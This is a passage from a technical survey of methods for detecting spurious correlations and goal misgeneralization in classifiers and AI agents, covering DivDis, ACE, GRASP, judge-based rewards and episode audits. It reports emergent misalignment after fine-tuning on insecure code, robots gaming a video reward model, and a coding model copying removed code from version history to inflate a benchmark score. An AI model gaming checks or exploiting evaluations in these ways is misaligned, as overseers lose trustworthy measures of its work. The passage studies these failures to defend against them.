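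Lee and colleagues use mutual information because rewarding disagreement could produce a second head that always gives the opposite of the first head's answer while still using the same feature. Suppose each head answers "waterbird" half the time. Their mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero if one head uses the background, the other uses the bird, and all four combinations of background and bird are equally common.

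DivDis then ranks the unlabeled images by how much the heads disagree, has the top few labeled (16 by default), and keeps the head that labels the most of them correctly. Ranking by a single model's uncertainty would miss these images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on datasets with complete correlations. In the first CelebA task, the label is "attractive" and the spurious feature is smiling. In the second, the label is wavy hair and the spurious feature is high cheekbones.

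| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CelebA, attractive | CelebA, wavy hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard training | 7.0% | 22.8% | 41.1% | 71.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5% | 40.5% | 59.8% | 34.0% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 39.8% | 61.3% | 83.7% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 71.5% | 68.5% | 67.1% |

DivDis does far better than the other methods on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but worse than standard training on the wavy-hair task. The comparison also favors DivDis, because the other methods had no unlabeled data. On Waterbirds, DivDis's unlabeled data was the standard validation set, which is balanced, so it had access to unlabeled exceptions.

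Two other comparisons are more informative. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that train directly on labeled images from the new distribution, even when those methods had 128 labels. Lee and colleagues also trained two ordinary models separately and used labels to choose between them, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 36.0%. Models trained this way tend to learn the same easy feature, so choosing between them helps little.

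DivDis can still miss a feature that is hard to learn. In one test, each input combined four small pictures of different kinds, and each picture predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best head for each kind of picture reached accuracies of 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4% when only that kind was informative. The last figure is close to guessing, although a model trained on that kind of picture alone reached 68.7%. If the intended feature is the hardest one to learn, a person choosing among the heads may find that none of them relies on it.

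The improvement was also small on X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the spurious feature was again the chest tube. For patients without a tube, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.717 to 0.737. To get this result, Lee and colleagues chose unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a tube, which required knowing that tubes mattered.

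### Two candidate goals for CoinRun

The same idea can work for agents, with candidate reward functions in place of heads. In Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues' *CoinRun* (2023), an agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right end, as in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved its observations from the first 50 time steps of each.

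ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one that matched reaching the right-hand end and one that matched getting the coin. A person could pick the right function by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. The agent then trained on the chosen function for another 100,000 time steps, still without real reward.

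Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. They also tested a "prudent" agent, which trained on the average of the two candidates, so no human had to choose between them.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the reward function a person chose | 71.70% |

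An agent that always moves right runs into many coins by accident, so improvement over that baseline is the fairer measure. The standard agent improved on it by 3.6 points and the last agent by 16.2. Armstrong and colleagues also show the last agent turning back for a coin it had passed, which is better evidence that its goal had changed.

The agent trained with ACE still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The reported results don't include how often an agent trained with the true reward in these levels would get the coin, so we can't tell how many of these failures come from a wrong goal and how many from lack of skill. ACE is also proprietary, which makes it hard to know what assumptions it relies on.

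The human only had to choose once between two images. But the 50 levels had to include some with the coin somewhere other than the end, and whoever set up the experiment knew that the coin's position was the problem. If the agent had explored more levels with the coin at the end, those levels could not have distinguished the two reward functions.

### How much the unlabeled data and the network matter

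ACE and DivDis both depend on what the unlabeled data contain. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this dependence for DivDis and D-BAT in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. D-BAT (Pagliardini and colleagues) trains its models one after another and makes each new one disagree with the earlier ones as often as possible.

Benoit and colleagues varied the share of unlabeled images on which the spurious feature and the intended one give the same answer. DivDis worked best when this share was 50%, because the two answers are then independent, so the balanced Waterbirds validation set is ideal for it. D-BAT worked best at 0%, where the two answers always differ. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other shares, and both fell to the level of guessing as the share approached 100%. Someone who doesn't know the spurious correlation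 can't measure this share, so they wouldn't know which method to choose. The method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) learns concepts that agree on the training data but differ on only some of the unlabeled inputs.

The choice of network also matters. Benoit and colleagues tried several architectures and pretraining methods, and the second best scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. No single choice was best on both of their datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which would do well.

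Adding more heads doesn't make up for this. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, DivDis reached 49.4% worst-group accuracy with two heads and 48.4% with five. A mathematical argument helps explain why. With two classes, a flexible network could learn any of the 1,024 possible labelings of ten unlabeled images while still fitting the training data. Benoit and colleagues prove that $n$ unlabeled images have $2n-1$ labelings that all differ from one another on at least half of the images, and that none of these labelings is better than guessing. DivDis and D-BAT work in practice because networks learn some features more readily than others, and the intended feature is often among the first few found.

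In their clearest experiment, they kept the training images fixed and changed only the unlabeled ones. With one unlabeled set, D-BAT reached 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet-18. With another, the fully connected network fell to 55.4% and ResNet-18 rose to 77.0%. Learning several explanations therefore makes the built-in preference that Lin and colleagues described less important, but doesn't remove it.

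### Reading a suspect direction from a fine-tuning update

Another approach, called GRASP, uses changes in a model's weights and needs neither exceptions nor unlabeled data. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) present it in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, which studies pretrained language models further trained on a narrow dataset.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' main example is a set of programs with hidden security flaws. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on such programs also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the training data presented the same programs as educational examples. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the model learns both a task (writing insecure code) and a trait (the manner of someone with malicious intent) from every program in the first version. The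 trait accompanies the task in every example, so counting examples can't separate them.

GRASP tries to separate them by how they change the model. It splits the gradient from each training example into a part for the trait and a part for the task, and makes three assumptions about them:

1. The trait is coherent. It changes each weight matrix in the same direction in every example, $u_S v_S^\top$, and only the strength varies, with an average of $\bar{\alpha}_S$.
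2. The task is complex. Its average gradient, $\mu_T$, is spread roughly evenly over $r_T$ different directions.
3. The correlation is surprising. The pretrained model didn't expect the trait to accompany the task, so the trait's gradient is much larger than the task's: $\bar{\alpha}_S \gg \lVert \mu_T \rVert_F$. It must also be much larger than the random variation between examples.

If these hold, the trait should dominate the total change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$. A singular value decomposition writes this change as a sum of simple components in order of strength. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input and changes one direction in its output, and the strongest has the directions $v_1$ and $u_1$. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

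$$|u_1^\top u_S| \cdot |v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{r_T}} \cdot \frac{\lVert \mu_T \rVert_F}{\bar{\alpha}_S} - \delta_N,$$

where $\delta_N$ comes from the random variation between examples and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as their number, $N$, grows. A value of 1 means that the strongest component matches the trait exactly. Suppose the dataset is large, so that the last term is negligible, and the task is spread over 25 directions. If the trait's gradient is five times as large as the task's, the match is at least 0.92. If it is only 0.4 times as large, the bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

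To remove the correlation, GRASP fine-tunes the model once in the normal way, finds the strongest component of each update, and throws the fine-tuned model away. It then repeats the fine-tuning, subtracting from every gradient the part that lies along that component:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^\top \rangle\, u_1 v_1^\top .$$

This leaves whatever the pretrained model already knew about the trait untouched.

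Gilligan-Lee and colleagues ran three experiments. The first used insecure code and a 32-billion-parameter model, and the second used subtly wrong medical advice and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the third, they fine-tuned the smaller model on financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the posts leaned to the political right and the rest were neutral.

| Experiment | Unwanted effect on unrelated questions | Normal fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, normal | Task score, GRASP |
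|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Wrong medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Financial advice | Rise in probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.137 | 0.061 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The figures for misaligned answers exclude incoherent ones. With those included, the insecure-code model's rate fell from 59.1% to 0.0%. A version of GRASP that used labeled answers to find the trait's direction did worse on this model, with a misalignment rate of 3.3% after two passes through the data.

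The third result is weaker than it looks because GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the score that normal fine-tuning had lost on financial advice. The pretrained model scored 1.69, and normal fine-tuning cut that by more than half. The second result compares small counts, since 2.7% of 800 answers is about 22.

In the second and third experiments, the strongest component made up about 60% of the update's total variance and was on average more than twice as strong as the next one. That fits the theory, but a large first component could also be part of the task. The first experiment provides better evidence, because blocking this component eliminated the misaligned answers but hardly affected the task.

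None of these experiments tested whether GRASP could reveal an unknown correlation, because the researchers already knew to measure misalignment or political leaning. The strongest component is a pair of long lists of numbers with no name attached. For new data, the researchers suggest inspecting the component and judging whether it looks like something worth removing.

### Would the correlation surprise an agent?

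Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't test agents or training with rewards, so we can only infer whether their assumptions could hold in generated worlds. There are reasons to doubt the third assumption in particular.

Whether GRASP detects a correlation depends on what the pretrained model already predicts. A model trained on ordinary images and video was probably trained on thousands of kettles next to stoves, and a world model trained on similar footage would reproduce that correlation. When a model learns to predict a given outcome, the gradient on its score for that outcome is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability it already assigns. An outcome given 95% probability therefore produces about a twentieth of the gradient of one given 1%. GRASP would probably miss the correlation between kettles and stoves because the agent's model already predicts it, which is also why the theorem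 doesn't apply to insecure code presented as teaching material. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this appropriate, since they count only surprising correlations as spurious. But an agent that heads for the stove would still fail in a kitchen where the kettle is somewhere else.

GRASP might work better on quirks that the world model itself introduces. If an image editor always put the target object in the center of the scene, or gave it slightly sharper edges, that pattern would differ from what a model pretrained on real footage had learned. A complex task would also help. If the task is spread over 100 directions, the theorem guarantees a match of at least 0.8 even when the two gradients are equally large. But an agent that starts from random weights hasn't learned anything that a correlation could contradict.

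Rewards also change the link between surprise and gradient. In fine-tuning, the data supply the answer even if the model gave it a low probability. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns from actions it has tried. If an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and takes the rewarded one with probability $\pi$, the expected gradient on its score for that action is $\pi(1-\pi)$. This is 0.25 when $\pi$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $\pi$ is 0.01. A very surprising behavior can therefore have a very small gradient, at least at first.

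Another difficulty is that the trait in GRASP's experiments is something added to the task, since a program can be insecure with or without a malicious manner. But in CoinRun, "run right" and "get the coin" require the same actions and earn the same reward in every training level, so it isn't clear that the gradient has separate parts for the two.

The second assumption may also fail, at least for language models that learn to reason through rewards. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines how much of the improvement from this training comes from the strongest component of the weight update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), a model that keeps only this component, scaled up to the size of the full update, reasons almost as well as the fully trained one. If agents' updates have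 the same structure, the component that GRASP would treat as suspect could contain most of what the agent was supposed to learn.

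## Searching an agent's recorded episodes

The methods for images and text start from a list of inputs, each with a correct label and a model's prediction. An agent's training run produces recorded episodes, with no label for the correct action at any step. Searching these episodes for error sets or slices requires first deciding what counts as an input, a label, a prediction and an error.

### Translating the terms

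Each role has several possible counterparts, and each of them misses something.

| Role in a classifier | Counterpart for an agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A single frame | Patterns over time, such as following another agent |
| Input | A whole trajectory | Small details, because long recordings need compressing |
| Input | A description of the level | Anything the description leaves out |
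| Label | Success or failure | How the agent got there |
| Label | Reward at each step | Features that matter long before the reward arrives |
| Prediction | The agent's action | The difference between two goals that call for the same action |
| Prediction | The critic's estimate of future reward | A proxy that guides the agent's actions but not the critic |
| Error | A failed episode | Reliance on a proxy that still leads to success |
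| Error | A return below the expected one | Failures that the estimate already allowed for |

A description of the level is useful because the agent's actions can't change it. In CoinRun, it would include the coin's position. For a generated world, the only description may be a text prompt such as "a kitchen with a kettle". If the world model always adds a stove beside the kettle, the prompt won't include the stove. The first frame is a reasonable substitute if it shows the goal.

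Trajectories depend on the agent's choices. An agent that walks straight to the stove may never turn toward the shelf where the kettle is, so the recording of its failure doesn't show the kettle in its unusual place.

Using success as the label can also hide a correlation that is present in every episode. In Waterbirds, the background varies from image to image, so we can count how often each background appears with each label. But every CoinRun level has a wall at the end, whether the agent succeeds or fails, so comparing successful episodes with failed ones shows no link between the wall and success. The correlation is between the positions of the coin and the wall, which are always together. To find it, we have to compare moments within episodes and notice that rewards arrive only near a wall. Armstrong and colleagues' ACE compared rewarded and unrewarded moments in this way. Even then,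 the wall is only one of many things the agent sees at the end of a level.

The gap between expected and actual return can help distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from poor execution. Langosco and colleagues' critic gave its highest values just before the end wall, so in a level with the coin elsewhere, its estimate should stay high until the agent reaches the wall and gets no reward. The estimate would more often be low when an agent is about to fall into a pit. But there would be no gap if the critic had learned to predict failure in levels where the coin is elsewhere.

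Many language-model agents train without a critic. One example is the Diplomacy player of Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It makes $K = 16$ attempts from the same starting conditions, and the training method compares each attempt's return with the average of the group:

$$A(\tau_i) = R(\tau_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R(\tau_j).$$

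Suppose success has a return of 1 and failure a return of 0. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 0.94 and the others' is −0.06. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, so a level where the proxy never works has the same advantages as one where it always works. The raw returns distinguish the two levels, and so does regret, which compares the agent's return with the best possible return instead of with the returns of its other attempts.

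### Grouping failed episodes

The closest counterpart to error slices comes from robotics. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) start with recordings of failures and the time of each failure. Working outward from that time, they keep a frame only if its CLIP embedding differs enough from that of the last frame they kept. A vision-language model then generates an explanation of the failure from these frames. A language model sorts the explanations into named groups several times, with differently worded instructions, and merges the results.

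They tested this on 100 simulated videos of kitchen tasks that experts had sorted into eight kinds of failure. The explanations agreed with the experts' in 76% of cases, according to a language model that compared them. The merged groups covered all eight kinds, while a single round of sorting covered 90% of them on average. On 30 videos of a real robot, only 57% of the explanations agreed.

The groups were also useful for training. A robot that navigated offices by camera often collided with thin protruding objects and featureless walls. After Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples near objects and walls like these, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%.

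A group like "misjudged a featureless wall" describes a weakness in perception. For an agent with the wrong goal, the explanation might be "walked past the kettle and stopped at the stove", which would be a very good clue. But the method needs a list of failures and the time of each, and an agent that competently does the wrong thing may have no obvious moment of failure. Gupta and colleagues also warn that the explanations can be plausible but wrong.

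Some methods for filtering failures would remove the ones that a search for proxies needs. *PEARL* (2026) compares pairs of attempts with different rewards while an agent is training. It clusters recent decisions from the worse attempts and, separately, from the better ones. If the center of a failure cluster falls inside a success cluster, the method drops the failure cluster, because behavior that also occurs in successes may not deserve a penalty. This is sensible for shaping rewards, but a search for proxies would lose the failures in which the agent heads for the stove, because that is also how it usually succeeds.

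### When another model decides what succeeded

A search through failures also assumes that the recorded rewards are right. In a simulator, a program can test for success by reading the positions of objects from the simulator's internal state. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) points out that generated video has no such state, so a simulator's success test can't simply be applied to it.

The usual substitute is a learned judge. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for 3D virtual worlds that learns from its own experience. Gemini sets the agent's tasks and scores the results. *WorldGym* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge frames of generated robot videos and reports high accuracy.

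Other results are less encouraging. In *VLAW* (2026), a smaller vision-language model accepted too many failures as successes when it had to answer yes or no. Counting an episode as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives. *SOLE-R1* (2026) examined robots that learned from a judge's scores alone. With general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the robots failed mainly by finding behavior that raised the score without completing the task. The judges gave partial credit for appearances, such as a gripper close to the object. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, reports that the best of thirteen detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on a robot manipulation benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the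 share of failures that a detector recognizes.

Random mistakes by a judge make a search harder, but mistakes that correlate with the spurious feature are worse. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed example. They fine-tuned a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that watches video. They then used the simulator's state to check which drawer the robot had opened. The table shows changes in percentage points from a starting policy that opened the correct drawer 17.2% of the time and only a wrong one 14.1%.

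| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's check of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on altered video (described below) | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The first row looks good if judged by success rate alone. The effect also appeared in a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training with Robometer and in 10.0% after training with the simulator's check.

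Robometer had also passed an ordinary accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Luo and colleagues show that this figure is a weighted average,

$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N},$$

where $S$ stands for successes, $F$ for all failures, $W$ for wrong-drawer failures, $N$ for the remaining failures, and $\lambda$ for the share of failures that are wrong-drawer ones. That share was only about 17%. Robometer easily recognized the remaining failures, in which the robot mostly achieved very little, but between a success and a wrong-drawer failure it did little better than chance (54%).

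Luo and colleagues explain the training result with a standard formula. If training maximizes reward but also penalizes departures from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is an episode's score and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. Successes scored 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all episodes together 0.32, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures grow. As a rough illustration, if we give each type of outcome its average score and set $\beta = 1$, successes rise from 17% to 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%.

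Such a judge can also make exceptions harder to find. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode as a success once the score passes a threshold. In one set of drawer episodes, this test accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of real successes. The rejected episodes would therefore include 27% of the real successes but only 11% of the wrong-drawer failures. Someone searching them for these failures would find fewer than in a random sample of the same size.

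Luo and colleagues propose a test to run before training. A reviewer watches a few hundred episodes from the starting policy and marks those in which the robot acts on the wrong object. If the judge's average score for these is higher than for the episodes they would replace, training will probably make them more common. The test gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. But the reviewer needs to have the category "wrong object" in mind, which is easier with drawers than with an unknown feature of a generated scene.

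To fix this, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started after each episode, render the video again, and have Robometer score the new version (the altered video in the table). The robot then gets no credit for moving the wrong drawer. This method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move the drawers back.

### Needless searches with correct answers

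Even a reliable reward doesn't reveal that an agent relies on a proxy if doing so leaves the result unchanged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward for a correct final answer. In one training run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, and no mathematical question had it. The tag had nothing to do with whether a search was necessary.

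They then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems where web search doesn't help. Each problem appeared once with the tag and once without. The table also shows a training run with a different cue, an instruction to put the final answer inside "answer" tags. The last row shows a model trained without any cue and tested with the web-index tag.

| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Searches with cue | Searches without | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without |
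|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Answer tag | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| None | 1.5% | 0.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |

The web-index tag raised needless searches by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, a smaller drop than in the model that had never trained with a cue. A needless search does little harm if the model ignores the results and solves the problem anyway. If half of the recorded problems had the tag, about 52% of the failures would have it, which is too small a difference for any method that starts from failures to use.

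The answer tag is easier to find, since about 74% of the failures would have it in the same calculation. Needless searches can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though, because accuracy fell by 11.8 points and searches rose by only 9.5. Someone reading the failures might well notice the tag but misunderstand its effect.

Looking at the agent's actions instead of its results would make the web-index tag obvious, because about 98% of the searches on GSM8K would come from problems with the tag. But this works only on the test problems. In training, the tag appeared only on factual questions, where searching was usually right, so the training record contains no tagged questions of other kinds that could expose the cue. Yang and colleagues could write test problems that exposed it because they had invented it.

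Yang and colleagues also tried adding exceptions, which were mathematics questions with the answer tag. When only factual questions had the tag in training, needless searches rose by 21.7 points on a harder set of mathematics problems. The increase was still 11.7 points when 20% of the tagged training questions were mathematical, and it disappeared at 30%. They ran each setting only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. In CoinRun, exceptions in just 2% of levels had helped a lot.

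Tags that looked like Python code caused few needless Python calls when attached to the mathematical questions. Yang and colleagues link this to how well the model learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its mathematical accuracy hardly changed. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. If agents generally learn such shortcuts only for skills they have mastered, the shortcuts will tend to appear just as failures become rare.

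To fix this, they had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches fell to almost zero without a loss of accuracy. The judge's instructions didn't mention the cue, so this approach works for unknown cues, but it requires someone to suspect that the agent is using tools needlessly. Unnecessary steps would be harder to identify for an agent in a generated kitchen.

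### Comparing groups of episodes

Another way to search without failure labels is to look for actions that are much more common in one group of recordings than in another. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, do this for agents that write software. A language model summarizes each action without the details of the particular task. An embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, which a further step arranges on a two-dimensional map. For each group $g$ out of $K$, Hodoscope then computes

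$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g} \hat f_{g'}(p),$$

where $\hat f_g(p)$ is the density of that group's actions at point $p$ on the map. A person looks at the places where the difference is large and decides whether the behavior there is a problem.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite removed code, this led to a previously unreported flaw. The original code was still in the project's version history, and one model in particular was copying it from there. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In a test on a known flaw of the same kind, only 2% of the model's actions revealed the flaw. A reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would have reached the first of these after about three actions, compared with 29 in random order.

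Claude Opus 4.6 described such an action as routine until Zhong and colleagues showed it a report of the problem. So a judge can miss a clue that stands out in a comparison.

However, the comparison needs a group that behaves differently. If every agent has trained in the same generated worlds, they may all head for the stove. Agents trained in worlds from a second generator could provide the contrast, unless that generator was trained on similar footage.

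*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) looks for suspicious links in the records of agents that have a memory. It treats the user's question, the memory, the reasoning and the response at each step as variables, and picks out pairs that are associated without a causal path from one to the other. The method doesn't need failures either, but it can't find a feature that isn't part of any variable.

### What changed over a training run

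Yan and colleagues compared different stages of training. Their agent was Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often break them. They recorded 6,400 games from two training runs, one successful and one unsuccessful, and searched the games in two ways.

One way was to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a few active features from a very long list. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. The autoencoder was applied to Gemma 3, a separate model that only read the game records. Yan and colleagues looked for features that became more or less common during training, and had a language model explain them and group related ones. The other way was to have one language model summarize each game and then each batch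 of games, and have another propose hypotheses from the batch summaries.

The summaries mostly captured broad strategy, such as growing hostility to Germany. The autoencoder found smaller habits that became more common during training, including the agent posing as Napoleon, switching languages in the middle of negotiations and producing garbled text. Both searches also uncovered problems with the environment and its tools, including failed tool calls and mismatches between the game's phase and its state.

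Two of the discoveries are especially relevant to a search for hidden correlations. The agent had begun sending duplicate messages, which a flaw in the reward function encouraged by giving 0.02 for each message in certain phases. The agent also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward, so the habit had spread from a rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one. In the unsuccessful run, the agent never learned to use the tool that ends a phase. The corresponding feature separated the two runs from the sixth batch onward, three batches before the rewards diverged.

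Yan and colleagues then had three developers of the environment judge the hypotheses. The developers found 90% of those from summaries helpful, compared with 85% from grouped features and 63% from single features.

An automated test gave nearly the opposite ranking. Language models had to decide which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis. The hypothesis made a significant difference for 26 of 29 grouped features (90%), 9 of 20 single features (45%) and 3 of 14 summaries (21%). This test is easier than reading ordinary records, because one of the two excerpts came from a place where the described behavior occurred.

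In a second user study, 32 people did the same task. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. Only 8 of the 18 hypotheses improved on that, 7 of the 12 from the autoencoder and 1 of the 6 from summaries. The hypothesis about tool and environment errors, one of the more useful for an audit, lowered accuracy to 25%. The figures for individual hypotheses are unreliable, because each hypothesis got only about 15 answers and some excerpts didn't contain the behavior. Still, the experts' approval was a poor predictor of whether a hypothesis would help a reader. Similarly, coherent slices didn't lead the students in Johnson and colleagues' study to correct conclusions.

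This search would probably have missed something like the lighting of a room, because the autoencoder analysis counted only features in the agent's own output, not in the environment's messages. It could detect a property of the world only if the agent mentioned it. Yan and colleagues also searched for features that correlated with high reward instead of late training, and about the same share passed the automated test. But that search would pick out features of good play along with features that merely accompany it.

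### An invented audit of a million episodes

The numbers in this example are made up. An agent has to reach a goal in generated worlds, and one million of its episodes are recorded. In all but 1,000 of them, the goal is on a lit platform. The agent has learned to go to lit platforms, so it fails in those 1,000 episodes. It also fails in 49,000 others for ordinary reasons, such as falling. An auditor who knows nothing about the platforms looks at 200 random failures.

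Exceptions are 0.1% of all episodes and 2% of the failures, so they are

$$\frac{1{,}000/50{,}000}{1{,}000/1{,}000{,}000} = 20$$

times as common among failures. That sounds like a strong signal, but the 200 failures would contain only about four exceptions. There is a 98% chance of seeing at least one, but the auditor would have to notice what sets those few apart from all the falls.

The table shows what happens when we change one assumption at a time.

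| Situation | Recorded failures | Exceptions among them | Expected in a sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fails on the exceptions | 50,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| The same, but the judge is wrong about a random 23% of episodes | 257,000 | 770 | 0.6 |
| The agent succeeds on the exceptions | 49,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent fails on the exceptions, but the judge passes them | 49,000 | 0 | 0 |
| There are no exceptions | about 49,000 | 0 | 0 |

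In the first situation, better tools would help. If a method sorted the failures into 25 equal slices and put all the exceptions in one, exceptions would make up half of that slice. To do this, the method would need an embedding that represents where the goal is and how the platform is lit. The auditor could also keep only the failures where the critic's estimate stayed high until the end. If that were true of every exception but only one in 50 of the other failures, 1,980 episodes would remain, and about half of them would be exceptions.

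The search would be much easier for someone who already suspected the platforms. With an executable feature test like those of Ravuru and Srivastava, they could check all one million episodes and find a failure rate of 100% without the lit platform and 4.9% with it. Even a fairly inaccurate test would help. If it flagged every exception but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other episodes, the failure rate among flagged episodes would still be about 14%.

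The main obstacle to such a check is knowing what to look for and recognizing it, rather than the number of recordings. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments, for signs that a model had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. In that search, Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and a web address is easy to recognize.

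The unreliable judge in the second row is as accurate as the best detector Li and colleagues cite, and it errs at the same rate on successes and failures. Most of the episodes it marks as failures are successes, and the exceptions are only three times as common among these episodes as in the whole record.

An agent that succeeds on the exceptions may have learned the right goal, or it may go to the lit platform first, find nothing there, and then look elsewhere. This detour lowers the return if later rewards count for less. With a discount of 1% per step, reaching the goal is worth 0.67 after 40 steps and 0.40 after 90. A search for unusually low returns among the successes could then find the exceptions, but it would also find every episode that was slow for some other reason.

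The failures will also contain no exceptions if the judge makes the same mistake as the agent and counts arriving at a lit platform as success. In that case, the agent has the wrong goal, and training has rewarded it for that. To distinguish this agent from a well-trained one, a person or a judge that doesn't share the bias has to check some of the recorded *successes*. A random sample of 200 episodes would have only about an 18% chance of containing an exception, and the auditor would have to watch about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

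If those 3,000 episodes contained no exceptions, the full million could still contain several hundred, or none. If there are none, the goal is on a lit platform in every episode, whether the episode succeeded or failed, and the recordings can't separate the goal from the lit platform, just as Waterbirds-100% can't separate birds from backgrounds.

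## Using regret to find levels that separate the goal from its proxy

Developers who train an agent in a simulator can choose its levels as well as search its recordings. Regret-based selection trains the agent more often on levels where it gets much less reward than it could have. Of the methods tested on agents so far, this is the closest to Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the training examples a classifier got wrong.

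*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training for minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralization. Its main example is a version of Langosco and colleagues' mouse maze in which the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

### Distinguishing levels

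Let $\theta$ be a level, $\pi$ a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $R$ the true goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's expected return in that level under the true goal, with later rewards counting slightly less. Regret is the gap between this and the best possible return:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other, so training there can't favor the right goal. A level is $C$-distinguishing if pursuing the proxy perfectly can cost more than $C$:

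$$G^R(\tilde\pi;\theta) > C \quad \text{for some } \tilde\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Most levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing, since the mouse could go to the corner and stay there. But if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets no reward and has zero regret, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

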